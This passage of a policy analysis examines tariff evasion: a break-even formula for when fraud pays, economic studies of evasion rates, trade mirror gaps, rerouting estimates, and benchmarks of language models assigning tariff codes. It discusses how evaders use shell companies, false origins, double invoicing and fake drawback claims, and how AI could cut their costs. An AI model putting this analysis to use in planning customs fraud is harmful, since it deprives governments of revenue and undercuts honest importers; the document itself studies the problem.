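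The government did not name the 19 companies, according to Radio Azattyk's *В Кыргызстане принудительно ликвидируют еще 19 компаний из-за санкционных рисков*, so outsiders can't check whether the owners have started again under new names. Tracing owners is difficult even with a company's name. The bank closures may do more good, since a new company still needs an account.

It is still unknown whether these steps have cut the flow of goods or only moved it, because Risinger and Hilgenstock's data end in 2025. The closest precedent is the EU's ban on sending dual-use goods through Russia to third countries, which began in February 2023. After the ban, fewer dual-use goods went missing on the way to Central Asia and Armenia than expected from the trend for unsanctioned goods, but some still did. Chupilkin and colleagues think the growing threat of US and European penalties on intermediaries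 also contributed. A watchdog report described by IntelliNews found that flows of "some" high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia were still growing in 2025.

Even good trade data for 2026 will be hard to interpret, because Russia has been obstructing the same routes for its own reasons. In late 2025 President Putin ordered tighter checks on goods arriving through Kazakhstan, and by November up to 10% of Russia's imports were stuck at the border, according to The Moscow Times (2026). A fall in Kyrgyz re-exports after April could result from the EU's ban, the company closures or Russia's customs checks. If Kazakhstan's exports of the two banned products to Russia rose at the same time, that would suggest the trade had moved there.

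## What evasion pays and how much of it there is

Unlike a sanctions evader, a tariff evader can gain no more than the duty saved, so one can work out, at least roughly, when evasion pays.

### The break-even formula

An importer weighing a false declaration has four quantities to consider:

- S is the duty saved, which is the tariff gap on the shipment.
- C is the cost of preparation, such as false papers, middlemen and extra freight. The evader spends it whether or not anyone notices.
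- p is the chance that the government catches the evader and collects.
- 3S is the repayment in that case. It assumes the treble damages of the False Claims Act, which already include the unpaid duty.

If nobody notices, the evader gains S − C. If the government does, the evader has the same S − C but must hand over 3S. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives an expected profit of S − C − 3pS, which is above zero when

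p < (S − C) ÷ 3S

The false origin in the first worked example saved $25,000. If it cost $2,500 to prepare, evasion would pay as long as p was below 30%. The costs in this table are invented.

| Duty saved (S) | Preparation cost (C) | Evasion pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $2,500 | 5.6% |
| $25,000 | $10,000 | 20% |
| $25,000 | $2,500 | 30% |
| $100,000 | $2,500 | 32.5% |

The break-even chance stays below one third, however high the duty. A tariff increase raises it most where the saving barely covered the cost, and hardly changes it where the saving was already much larger. AI assistance enters the calculation by lowering C, which has the same effect.

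Much of C is probably a cost per shipment, so evasion can be profitable on valuable goods even when the duty rate is low. In the Barkha Wholesale case, the alleged missing duty was under 6% of the jewelry's value but still came to about $56,000 per entry.

Economic theory doesn't settle whether higher taxes cause more evasion. Fisman and Wei (2003) explain in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* that a 1972 model by Allingham and Sandmo predicts they do, but only under particular assumptions about punishment and attitudes to risk. A 1974 model by Yitzhaki predicts the opposite if the punishment is proportional to the tax evaded, as treble damages are. The formula helps to show why. If C is zero, S cancels out and the tax rate doesn't affect whether evasion pays, but a higher rate still raises the sums at stake, which may put off a cautious evader.

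### Prison, conscience and empty companies

The formula includes only money. An evader who could spend years in prison will want a chance of detection well below 30%, and a company with a known brand may lose customers or its bank. Many people also won't lie to customs, however low the chance of detection. If the real chance is well below 30%, nearly every importer would cheat if only money mattered, and plainly many do not.

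It also treats each shipment separately. If p is 1% per shipment and an importer sends 100, CBP has about a 63% chance of catching at least one. If that discovery leads auditors to the other 99, the scheme as a whole has a negative expected return, even though each shipment looked worth the risk on its own.

The formula also omits factors that make evasion more attractive. The 3S term applies in full only if the evader can pay it, and a shell company can't. If L is the most the government can collect, the condition becomes p < (S − C) ÷ L. The shell company in the earlier undervaluation example saved $1.12 million, and the government could collect only its $50,000 bond. Even if the scheme cost $100,000 to prepare, the right-hand side is about 20. Since p can't exceed 1, evasion pays even when discovery is certain. Solvent defendants may also pay less than 3S. Perfectus settled for far less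 than the duties it allegedly evaded, though it also had criminal convictions.

The person who gains from tariff evasion may not be the one who takes the risk. Under "delivered duty paid" terms, an overseas seller quotes one price and handles shipping, customs and duty. This is legal, but *China's $112 billion cargo gap shows record suspected US tariff evasion* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by ThePrint, reports that some sellers offer delivery from China at $0.70 a kilogram with taxes included. An honest seller could hardly quote such a price, because the duty on finished goods depends on their value, not their weight. The head of one freight company said he had lost small customers to offers to deliver $1,000 of goods for $1,200, when the duty alone should have been another $1,000. The buyer keeps most of the saving and may not know that anyone broke the law.

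An honest importer may lose sales to competitors who cheat. Michael Kersey, whose lawn mower company paid tariffs of up to 45% on its Chinese goods, believes evasion lets rivals undercut him by 10% to 20%. The formula compares cheating with a profit of zero, but an importer in Kersey's position may be comparing it with a loss.

### Do higher tariffs lead to more evasion?

Nobody observes evasion directly, so economists look for signs of it by comparing the exporter's and importer's records of the same trade. Fisman and Wei compared the exports to mainland China that Hong Kong recorded in 1998 with the imports from Hong Kong that China recorded, for 1,663 products. The gap was wider for products that China taxed more heavily. Each extra percentage point of tax, counting both the tariff and value-added tax, went with a gap about 3% wider.

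Hong Kong also re-exported goods from other places, worth more than five times its own exports. China wrongly credited some of these to Hong Kong, so for the average product it recorded more imports than Hong Kong had sent. But China taxed both kinds of goods at the same rate, so there is no obvious reason for this error to be larger where taxes were higher. The link between the gap and the tax rate is therefore good evidence of evasion, even though the size of the gap is weak evidence.

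China's move to uniform furniture tax rates in 1997 gave Fisman and Wei something close to an experiment. In 1996, the highest and lowest rates within a four-digit furniture heading were on average 20 points apart, and the gap between reported exports and reported imports was 64% higher for the products with the highest rates than for those with the lowest. After the change, that difference shrank to about 3%. This points to misclassification, as does their finding that a product's gap was smaller when similar products were also highly taxed, since importers then had no similar low-tax code to declare. They found only limited evidence of understated prices.

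Taken literally, the 3% figure limits how much revenue a tax can raise. If true trade stays constant and recorded imports shrink by 3% for each percentage point of tax t, revenue is proportional to t × e^(−0.03t), which peaks at a tax of about 33%. NBER's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2002), which summarizes an early version of the study, gives a similar turning point, with evasion rising steeply above the median rate of 34%. For the United States, Pujolas and Rossbach (2026) estimate in *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism* that revenue peaks at tariffs of 20% to 30%. Their equations assume importers pay the full rate, so evasion probably lowers the peak there too. They also found that a fifth of US tariff rates were already above their peaks in January 2026, the month before the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA duties.

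Evasion also depends on whether an official can tell what a good should cost. Javorcik and Narciso (2008), in *Differentiated products and evasion of import tariffs*, compared German export records with the import records of Eastern European countries. An extra percentage point of tariff widened the gap between the two sets of records by 0.4% for goods with a known market price, such as copper, and by 1.7% for differentiated goods, such as designer jackets, which have no such price. Importers seem to have lied about price rather than quantity or tariff code.

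In an earlier version of Javorcik and Narciso's paper, which covered ten countries from 1992 to 2003, the link between tariffs and the gap was strongest in Russia and Ukraine, where firms reported considerable corruption in customs. There was no link in Slovenia, where firms reported the least. We therefore can't take a number for the United States today from the Chinese or Eastern European results. Those results also differ on the method of evasion, perhaps because average tariffs in Eastern Europe were lower, so importers had less to gain from declaring goods under a neighboring code.

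Middlemen may help importers evade tariffs. In *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei studied goods from 29 countries that reached China between 1996 and 2001, about 23% of which went through Hong Kong. China charged the same tariff on either route, so going through Hong Kong had no legal tax advantage. Yet for each extra percentage point of tariff, the share going through Hong Kong rose by 0.29 points. At the average tariff of 19%, that comes to 5.5 points, or almost a quarter of the trade through Hong Kong.

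The link disappeared for products that mostly entered China under legal exemptions, as expected if evasion was the motive. The estimate of a quarter is less certain. When Fisman and colleagues looked only at how each product's route changed as its own tariff changed, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.17 points, which would explain roughly 9% to 14% of the indirect trade. The incentive to ship indirectly is stronger in today's US trade, because a third country can offer a lower duty rate as well as a middleman willing to help.

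### The $112 billion mirror gap

A mirror gap is the difference between the exports one country records and the imports its partner records. In 2025, China recorded $112 billion more in exports to the United States than the United States recorded in imports from China. The gap was the largest ever, and ThePrint puts it at as much as a quarter of China's shipments.

Several innocent causes can produce a mirror gap:

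- Many countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports. This makes imports look larger and can hide evasion. US customs value leaves both out, so it should matter less here.
- Two countries may disagree about goods that pass through a third place, as China and Hong Kong did.
- Customs officers tend to watch imports more closely than exports.
- China refunds tax to exporters, which gives them a reason to report every sale and perhaps to exaggerate.
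- Goods that leave in December may arrive in January.

The change in the gap between US and Chinese trade records is more suspicious than its size. Before the tariffs of Trump's first term, the United States recorded more imports from China than China recorded in exports to the United States. This reversed around 2020, according to The Deep Dive's *$112 Billion in Chinese Goods Slipped Past Trump’s Tariffs Last Year* (2026), and the gap has widened every year since. Federal Reserve research attributed nearly two thirds of the earlier gaps to tariff evasion. That share may not hold for 2025, when tariffs and trade routes were very different.

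A national total also includes only some kinds of evasion. Undervaluation appears in full, but misclassification doesn't appear because a wrong code moves the value to another line without changing the sum. Origin laundering appears only if the Chinese exporter truthfully named the United States as the destination. If the exporter named Vietnam, neither country counts the goods as trade between China and the United States.

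Bloomberg Economics estimated in December 2025 that if evasion explained the gap, about $3.5 billion in duty had gone uncollected since February. At the 34.7% rate that Penn Wharton measured for Chinese goods that November, duty on the whole $112 billion gap would be nearly $39 billion, so the estimate presumably covers only part of the gap, such as its recent growth.

### How much of Vietnam's export boom was Chinese?

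Vietnam's exports to the United States rose by $52.8 billion between 2018 and 2021, and its imports from China also grew quickly. *Exports in Disguise?*, by Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, uses records of individual shipments to estimate how much of the export growth was Chinese goods rerouted through Vietnam. For each eight-digit product and quarter, the paper compares Vietnam's imports from China with its exports to the United States and takes the smaller figure as the most that could have been rerouted.

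The result depends heavily on how closely the two flows must match.

| Where the product must both arrive and leave | Rerouted share of Vietnam's US exports, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Anywhere in Vietnam | 18.2% |
| The same province | 7.4% |
| The same firm | 1.8% |

Matching across the whole country overcounts. For example, clothing makers in two provinces bought Chinese wool yarn, while a Swiss-owned factory in a third province made most of the yarn that went to America. Matching within a firm undercounts, because related companies can split the work. In a kitchen cabinet evasion case that CBP decided, the firms were separate but all in the same province. The researchers therefore prefer the provincial figure.

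On that measure, rerouting explains 8.8% of the growth in exports, work done in Vietnam 39.8%, materials imported from China a fifth, and materials imported from elsewhere 31%. The average tariff increase of 12.5 percentage points raised the rerouted share by 1.74 percentage points. Newly founded firms accounted for nearly all of that rise, and firms with Chinese or Hong Kong owners accounted for more than half.

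The method can err in both directions. If a factory imports finished parts and screws them together, the tariff code usually changes, so the goods count as Vietnamese exports with Chinese content. A flow can also match even if the American importer truthfully declared the goods as Chinese. The data end in 2021, before the tariffs of 2025. More recent trade suggests that American tariffs explain only part of Vietnam's export growth. Vietnam's exports to other countries rose by about $34 billion in one year, roughly as much as its exports to the United States did, according to The Maritime Executive's *Vietnam Is Winning the Trade Wars*.

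### Five estimates in the White House report

For its August 2026 report on transshipment, the White House collected five estimates of how much trade is involved each year.

| Source | Value | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $40 billion | Goods that a statistical model of trade flows treats as rerouted | 2023 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | $60 billion | Products under the 2018 duties where China lost US market share to a third country that was buying relatively more from China | 2025 |
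| Exiger | $75 billion | Shipments into and out of a third country that match in code, timing and value, plus an allowance for what the screening missed | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Commerce Department | $109 billion | The fall in US imports from China, for products where imports from elsewhere rose | 2025 |
| Altana | $303 billion | Goods that move from one facility through an intermediary facility to the United States | A year |

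The Commerce figure measures all trade that moved, whatever the reason. If an American retailer stops buying chairs from a Chinese factory and buys them from a Mexican one that uses Mexican wood, the whole order counts. Altana's total is broader still, covering goods that reach the United States from Southeast Asia and Mexico, according to Bloomberg's *Rerouted US Imports Avoiding Trump Tariffs Top $300 Billion* (2026). The White House concedes that this total may include goods that a factory actually transformed on the way. Altana and Exiger also sell tools for tracing supply chains, so a large total may help their business.

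Two of the figures are midpoints. The Council's estimates range from $34.2 billion to $89.6 billion, and the White House uses $60 billion, although it calls the method behind the lower estimate "more central." That method counts only the rise in a third country's market share after the tariffs, while the upper estimate can include trade that existed before 2018. For the other figure, the White House took the halfway point between the $51.1 billion in suspect shipments that Exiger directly identified and a rough upper limit of $100 billion.

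The mean of the five estimates, about $117 billion, isn't useful because they cover different years, products and definitions. It also depends mostly on Altana's figure, which is the least specific to fraud. The White House warns that the five are neither additive nor directly comparable, but it also says they converge, even though the highest is more than seven times the lowest. None of them is designed to count undervalued goods, or misclassified goods that come straight from China, so they can't give a total for tariff evasion.

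The most informative figure is probably one the White House offers as a cross-check. Commerce analysts adapted the Vietnam method and counted goods only if the same eight-digit product arrived from China and left for the United States from the same local region in the same quarter. They found $67 billion of such goods moving through Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025 and estimated the lost duty at $28 billion. Some of these matching flows may still be legitimate trade, because in a large industrial region one company may import a component for local use while another makes the same component for export.

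Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for American producers, gives a much lower estimate. Its *CPA Releases New China Transshipment Monitor* attributes $4 billion in lost duty to transshipment over about a year. Its *Washington’s $70 Billion in Lost Protection* compares the 62% average rate that US law prescribed for Chinese goods with the 38% that the Treasury collected. The group attributes $66 billion of the $70 billion difference to exclusions, deferred payments and weak enforcement. The losses from weak enforcement could include some evasion, but the group's economist blames Washington's own choices for most of the gap.

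### Two losses with the same digits

The White House's central case produces "$19 billion to $26 billion" twice, for two different losses.

| Step | Lost tariffs | Lost federal revenue from lower GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouted goods | $75 billion | $75 billion |
| Multiply by | The tariff difference, 25% or 35% | 1.5 to 2.0, for lost GDP of $113 billion to $150 billion |
| Then multiply by | Nothing further | 17%, the federal share of GDP |
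| Result | $19 billion or $26 billion | $19 billion to $26 billion |

Lost tariffs are the duty that importers would have paid on the rerouted goods had they declared them as Chinese. They reach $34 billion at the White House's highest tariff difference, 45%. The other loss is mainly income and payroll taxes on American production that the imports supposedly displaced. Rogelberg reports this second loss and then suggests that the $112 billion mirror gap shows the fraud may be larger still, but the two aren't comparable because the loss is tax revenue and the gap is the value of goods. Goldman's $40 billion figure also refers to two different things. In the White House report it is the value of goods rerouted in 2023, while ABC7's *Trump task force uncovers more than $1B in alleged trade fraud* (2026) cites a 2025 Goldman forecast that evasion could eventually cut tariff revenue by roughly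 $40 billion.

The lost-GDP figure is much weaker than the lost-revenue figure. It depends on each dollar of rerouted imports replacing a dollar of American production, and on a multiplier of 1.5 to 2.0 that the White House itself assumed. Many of these goods were Chinese imports before the tariffs, and buyers who could no longer get them cheaply might turn to a real Vietnamese factory instead of an American one. The same goods also can't account for both losses in full. If they had been declared honestly, importers would have paid the tariff but the goods would still have competed with American products, and if American products had replaced them, there would have been no imports to tax.

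A simpler problem with the tariff loss estimate is that it assumes too large a difference between the duty on Chinese goods and the duty on the third country's goods. Penn Wharton found that the average duty collected on Chinese goods was 23.4% in May 2026, which is below the White House's lowest assumption for the difference even before subtracting the third country's duty. York and Durante put the collected rate for all US imports at 7.2%. Using that as the third country's rate gives a difference of about 16 points, which would make the loss on $75 billion roughly $12 billion. That is probably too low, because evaders have most reason to reroute the goods with the highest duties, but 16 points is a better starting point than 45%.

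### What the Task Force's first billion says about p

The Trade Fraud Task Force announced in July 2026 that it had passed $1 billion in recoveries and alleged losses, less than a year after its launch. According to ABC7, the total includes settlements, penalties, restitution and forfeited assets, plus about $150 million from pending cases. The Perfectus settlement, for false declarations that ended in 2014, accounts for nearly $550 million, which leaves roughly $300 million from all the other concluded cases.

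Dividing such a total by an estimate of evasion does not give a reliable p, because the result depends heavily on which total is used. The White House's central estimate of tariff loss, at a 35% difference, is $26 billion a year. A total of $300 million is about 1% of that loss, far below the break-even chance. But CBP assessed $25.8 billion on shipments with discrepancies in the 526 days after the January 2025 inauguration, or about $18 billion a year. That is roughly 70% of the same loss, far above the break-even chance.

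Neither ratio is a proper estimate of p. The Task Force total leaves out most of the duty that CBP recovers without going to court, and it includes penalties as well as unpaid duty. CBP's assessments include honest mistakes, errors in code and value unrelated to rerouting, and amounts that some importers will never pay. Cases also surface years after the shipments, so this year's total reflects evasion from several earlier years, when tariffs were lower.

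Fully auditing a random sample of entries would give a far better estimate of how much evasion exists, and so of the share that CBP catches. The US tax authorities once did this with income tax returns, comparing what people had reported with what intensive audits found. Cases that begin with a tip or a suspicious pattern can't provide such an estimate, because they reveal only the evasion that someone already had a reason to look for.

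The cases suggest that p varies a great deal between evaders. Whistleblowers brought the cases behind several of the largest settlements, and Assistant Attorney General Colin McDonald, who leads the Task Force, acknowledged their key role. A shell company run from abroad has few people who might report it, and Carrie Owens, a former CBP enforcement official, told ThePrint that CBP is left to go after American companies because foreign shell companies are so hard to pursue. An unnamed US official told Bloomberg that the Department of Homeland Security had moved staff from several trade-crime units to immigration enforcement, which would lower p for everyone.

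Delay helps the evader too. In a January 2026 webinar, a CBP official warned companies that had reported suspected evaders that an investigation and later proceedings could take several years. In the meantime, the evader can use the money, and a shell company has plenty of time to close.

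## How well language models assign tariff codes

An AI assistant can make misclassification easier, or help an importer avoid it, only if it can classify goods. In tests published since late 2025, the best language models usually found the right broad category but often missed the exact code. Some of this shortfall is due to the tests, because experts disagree about many of the answers.

### Why the task is hard

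The Harmonized System has 96 chapters, 1,228 headings and 5,612 six-digit subheadings, according to *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026). The US schedule divides these further, into ten-digit codes. Errors compound across the levels, so a classifier that chose correctly 90% of the time at each of five levels would reach the right ten-digit code only 59% of the time.

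Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* that classification is difficult because the rules compete. The size of the tariff schedule is a smaller obstacle, since the schedule is public and a model can look things up in it. A classifier has to consider what a good is made of, what form it takes, what it does, which component gives it its essential character, whether it is a part or a complete article, and whether any heading names it. A legal note in one chapter may then move the good to another. A model that considers only the material can choose the wrong code and still justify it with a fluent explanation that cites real rules.

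Descriptions also often leave out the fact that determines the code. Kim and colleagues worked with cargo descriptions from a container terminal in Busan, South Korea. One listed frozen "neckbones" with their weight and freight terms but no species, and the code for meat depends on the animal. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that supplied the study's answer labels, presumed pork. For a container of Pirelli tires, it inferred passenger cars from the brand. These guesses are reasonable, but a customs broker would have asked for the missing information. Because the labels include such guesses, the study measures how closely small models match a larger one, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, not how often they are right.

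Small models sometimes invent codes too. Kim and colleagues prevent this by letting the model choose only digits that continue a real code, so after 3919 it can add only 10 or 90. The result is always a real code, though it may be the wrong one.

### Wrong, defensible and cheapest

A code is wrong if no reasonable reading of the headings and notes supports it. For example, a code for knitted trousers is wrong for jeans because denim is woven.

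A defensible code is one that a competent classifier could support from the rules, even if a colleague would choose another. Zhang and colleagues give the control board of a washing machine as an example. It could go under the heading for electrical control panels or the subheading for washing-machine parts, and both have precedents.

The cheapest defensible code is the one an importer picks from such a pair because its duty is lower. Suppose one code for the control board carries a 3% duty and the other is duty-free. Choosing the duty-free code saves $3,000 on $100,000 of boards. If the boards are Chinese and only the duty-free code is exempt from the forced-labor duty, the choice saves $15,500.

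Benchmarks don't make these distinctions. They record whether the model's code matches a single label, so a defensible alternative counts as a mistake.

### Scores on two benchmarks

In *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) built a benchmark from 18,731 published CBP rulings and held back 200 of them for the final test. Their best model, a version of Meta's Llama that they had trained further on the other rulings, assigned the correct ten-digit code to 40% of the test products, compared with 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

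*HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 632 products from a large online marketplace, with sellers' messy descriptions. Two experts labeled each product, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The best system, GPT-5 as an agent with web search and product images, scored 46.8% on ten-digit codes, compared with 95% for human experts.

Zhang and colleagues tested their own system on the same 632 products. It follows a fixed sequence instead of letting the model plan its own search:

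1. Extract the product's material, form and function from the description.
2. Retrieve about 40 candidate headings, then cut them to about ten using the heading texts.
3. Load the legal notes that apply, and cut the list to three.
4. Choose a subheading.
5. Give the three best codes, with arguments for and against each and quotations from the notes.

The system works with the Chinese schedule, which shares only the first six digits with the American one, so it has no ten-digit score.

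| Test | System | Right at six digits | Right at ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 200 products | Llama trained on rulings | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| ATLAS, 200 products | GPT-5 | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| HSCodeComp, 632 products | GPT-5 with images | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| HSCodeComp, 632 products | GPT-5 agent with search and images | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| HSCodeComp, 632 products | Fixed workflow | 64.2% | Not tested |

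The six-digit scores in the table are close together. Training on rulings raised Llama's score from 20.7% to 57.5%, only four products out of 200 ahead of GPT-5. Web search added about two percentage points to GPT-5's score. The gaps are much wider at ten digits. When GPT-5 worked alone and had the first six digits right, it completed the code correctly a little under half the time on both tests. The model trained on rulings did so about 70% of the time, and the agent with search 75%. The last four digits seem to be largely a matter of looking things up, while the first six take judgment.

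Yang and colleagues sorted wrong answers into outdated codes, codes that do not exist, and real codes that were wrong for the product. Search tools removed many errors of the first two kinds, so most of the remaining errors were of the third kind, which is also the hardest for a busy person to notice. Taking a vote among up to 16 attempts barely changed the score, and giving the best agent the experts' written decision rules lowered its score from 46.8% to 43.8%.

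The fixed workflow had a similar limit. In 102 of its 158 heading errors, it kept the labeled heading through every filtering step but ranked another heading first.

### When the model and the label disagree

The workflow's six-digit code differed from the benchmark's label for 226 products. Zhang and colleagues used a second language model to judge each disagreement from the text of the rules, and a human expert then confirmed or overrode the result.

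| Verdict | Products | Share of all 632 |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow and label agree (not audited) | 406 | 64.2% |
| Rules favor the workflow's code | 96 | 15.2% |
| Both codes are defensible | 83 | 13.1% |
| Rules favor the label | 34 | 5.4% |
| Faulty description or label | 13 | 2.1% |

Some of these corrections are convincing. For example, the benchmark had put Nike running shoes in a catch-all subheading, although the adjacent one names training shoes. Zhang and colleagues report a corrected accuracy of 85.8%, or 96.2% if defensible codes also count as right, but calculating from their counts gives about 81.5% and 94.6%.

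Even the lower figures are probably too high. The audit covered only products where the workflow and the label disagreed, so it could not find those where both gave the same wrong code. The human expert also saw another model's verdict before giving their own. By contrast, Yang and colleagues had a new expert relabel a tenth of the products and found 2% disagreement, which is hard to reconcile with the audit's finding that about one label in six was wrong. The true six-digit accuracy is probably between 64% and 81%.

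### A screen film for a phone

One product in the benchmark is a pack of 50 "hydrogel" films for phone screens, made of thermoplastic polyurethane. Working out its code takes four steps.

1. The material is plastic, which points to chapter 39. The use suggests the heading for phones and their parts, but a phone works without the film, so the film is hardly a part.
2. Three headings in chapter 39 are plausible. Heading 3919 covers self-adhesive plates, sheets, film and other flat shapes. Heading 3920 covers other plates, sheets and film, and 3926 covers other articles of plastic.
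3. The word "other" matters, because those two headings take only what the more specific ones leave. If the film is self-adhesive, it goes in 3919.
4. Subheading 3919.10 is for narrow rolls. The film comes in pieces, so the code is 3919.90.

According to Zhang and colleagues, a model that classifies this product by material alone will often choose 3926.90. The benchmark's experts chose the same code, so this careless method was scored as correct, while the workflow was scored as wrong even though it applied the rules.

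The third step depends on the film being self-adhesive, but the listing Zhang and colleagues quote does not mention adhesive. The workflow added that detail when it extracted the product's attributes. It is very likely true, since most screen films are self-adhesive. If it were false, heading 3919 would not apply, and the choice would be between the other two headings.

The workflow was also inconsistent. Plastic strand thicker than 1 mm belongs in heading 3916 whatever the plastic, but the workflow gave 1.75 mm 3D printer filament the code for the raw plastic, the same mistake it had avoided with the film.

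### Scores that flatter and scores that understate

Published rulings make a convenient test because CBP has already supplied the answers. But they are on the open web, so models may have read them in training, and Yang and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for this. GPT-5's score of 25% suggests that it had not memorized many. A system can also look up rulings while it works. In *How We Measured 96.5% 10-digit HTS Accuracy*, the vendor Harmonize.ai reports 96.5% at ten digits on the ATLAS test for a system that uses OpenAI's o3-mini and searches an index of 73,962 CBP rulings. Without tools, o3-mini scored 1.3% at ten digits on another test, HSCodeComp. Harmonize.ai lists several safeguards against inflated results, but removing the 200 test rulings from the index is not one of them. If the index included them, the system could have looked up the answers. That would be useful to an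 importer whose product CBP has already ruled on, but the score would be weak evidence of accuracy on new products.

The ATLAS descriptions are also tidier than real ones. Yuvraj and Devarakonda had GPT-4o-mini write each product description from the full ruling, with the correct code in its input. These descriptions are likely to include the facts that CBP found decisive and omit those that didn't matter.

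A test on export controls had the same problem. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to classify items under the US export-control list, which has its own codes and often depends on technical thresholds. In IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, the model combined rules from different parts of the regulations, converted units correctly and recognized an Nvidia accelerator board from a picture alone. But it also used hints, writing in one answer that the figures in the question matched the thresholds in a particular control. The test was qualitative and produced no accuracy score.

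Kim and colleagues found that their model's confidence in each digit of a tariff code closely tracked its accuracy, so a broker could accept the confident answers and review only the rest. IAPS's view that a model must be at least as reliable as a licensing officer to save any work therefore seems too strict for tariff codes. IAPS reasons that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one.

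Other features of the tests push scores down. Importers ask for rulings when they are unsure, so a test built from rulings has more hard cases than ordinary trade does. HSCodeComp left out products that repeated a category and code already in the set, which gives common, easy goods less weight than they have in real trade. Models also had to answer without asking the seller anything. Requiring an exact match at ten digits is stricter than duty purposes usually need, since the last two digits of a US code are normally for statistics and do not affect the rate. At eight digits, the best agent on HSCodeComp scored 52.4%.

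Most of the scores above are for models from 2025, and the newest is from the first half of 2026. Models have improved quickly since then, so an importer using a current assistant should get better results, though these tests can't show how much better.

Accuracy is already very high for familiar goods. In *Operationalization of Machine Learning with Serverless Architecture*, Kandappareddigari, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (not a language model) on more than 800,000 records of products that Schneider Electric ships. It matched the company's codes 98% of the time. Most of those products resemble ones in its training data. The figure also measures consistency with the company's past decisions, so the model would reproduce any mistakes the company's reviewers had missed.

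### Asking for the lowest duty

All these tests measure how well a model finds the code that fits a product. An importer may instead ask for the code with the lowest duty. The two codes can be the same, but only the second depends on tariff rates. When the forced-labor duties took effect in July 2026 with exemptions for certain codes, the code that best fit a control board stayed the same, but the one with the lowest duty may have changed.

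Customs lawyers routinely ask the second question, and it is fair as long as the answer is one of the defensible codes and the goods are described truthfully. In the audit, the workflow's code and the label were both defensible for 83 of the 632 products, or 13%. The real share could be higher, because nobody looked for alternatives where the two agreed. If the same share, by value, of an importer's $10 million of goods had two defensible codes, and their duty rates differed by ten percentage points, always choosing the lower-duty code would save $130,000 compared with always choosing the higher-duty one. An importer who ignored the rates and chose each about equally often would save $65,000.

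Error and selective choice look alike on one declaration but different across many, because honest errors should raise the duty about as often as they lower it. If an importer had 20 disputed codes and each was equally likely to err in either direction, the chance that all 20 lowered the duty would be about one in a million. Such a pattern would show that the importer cared about the rate, but it would not prove fraud, since an honest importer may also prefer the cheaper of two good codes.

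All of this relies on the ability to list the plausible codes for a product, with the arguments for and against each. An honest importer can use the list to choose the best-supported code, or to see that the product needs a binding ruling. An evader can use it to find a low-duty code and a respectable argument for it. A customs officer can check whether the declared code is on the list, but would still need to use this check with care at current scores. The workflow's three best six-digit codes included the benchmark's label for 78.3% of products, so an officer who stopped every shipment whose code was missing from the list would stop about 22% of shipments declared exactly as the benchmark's experts would have declared them.

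All three users also depend on the description of the goods. If an importer describes honey as rice syrup, a model that returns the code for syrup has classified the description correctly. Better classification would help officers find goods that are described truthfully but filed under the wrong code. To detect that the syrup is honey, they would need a laboratory test or a witness.

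## Which costs of fraud an AI assistant could lower

A list of plausible tariff codes is useful to an evader, but it is only one of the things a fraud requires. Whether AI will increase tariff evasion depends on what the rest costs, and on whether cost is what holds people back. The argument that it will has three premises:

1. Evasion takes expertise, consistent paperwork, intermediaries, and people who are willing to lie.
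2. AI assistants make some of these cheaper.
3. Cheaper preparation means more fraud.

### Expertise, paperwork, intermediaries and people

An assistant helps most by supplying expertise, because customs rules are long and technical and trade lawyers are expensive. This matters less for crude fraud, since halving the price on an invoice takes no knowledge of customs law. An evader needs expertise mainly for frauds that resemble lawful practice, such as a false first-sale claim, because someone may later have to defend them.

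Paperwork is hard to get right because the invoice, shipping papers and certificate of origin have to agree, and investigators look for places where they don't. In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, Arnold (2026) notes that evaders are often caught through errors in shell-company filings. Registration errors for a single ship, the MT Koti, led UN investigators to evasion networks they hadn't known about. If an assistant prevents such errors, it lowers the chance of detection as well as the cost of preparation.

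A lot of customs fraud needs no forgery. In double invoicing, the real supplier writes the false invoice. Many entries also reach liquidation without anyone asking for supporting documents, so the evader may never have to produce them.

Better paperwork may help false drawback claims the most. Drawback is a refund of 99% of the duty on imported goods that a company later exports, and higher tariffs make it larger. A dishonest company can claim it for exports that never happened, so the fraud consists almost entirely of documents. According to the Trade Fraud Task Force, a German company and its US subsidiary agreed to pay $1.9 million over allegations that they used fake invoices and shipping records to pass off domestic sales as exports.

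Intermediaries can help or hinder fraud. One customs broker received a 10-month prison sentence for falsifying the quantities of imported cigars, a fraud that cost the government more than $500,000 in excise tax. But the plastic bag importer Redi-Bag allegedly hid the true origin of its goods from its own broker, presumably because the broker would have objected. Importers may file without a broker, though few do. If AI assistants made this easier, fewer declarations would pass through a professional who must point out errors.

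An assistant can also do clerical work that an employee might refuse to do. A bookkeeper who prepares a second set of invoices may later become a whistleblower, so an evader may benefit more from having one fewer person know about the fraud than from saving the wages.

### Why small importers change most

The third premise is easiest to test with the break-even formula. Evasion pays if the chance of being caught, p, is below (S − C) ÷ 3S, where S is the duty saved and C is the cost of preparation. Suppose an assistant cuts C from $15,000 to $1,000, and a false origin saves 35 percentage points of duty. S is then $17,500 on a $50,000 shipment and $350,000 on a $1 million shipment. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real costs.

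| Duty saved (S) | Break-even chance if C is $15,000 | Break-even chance if C is $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $17,500 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| $350,000 | 31.9% | 33.2% |

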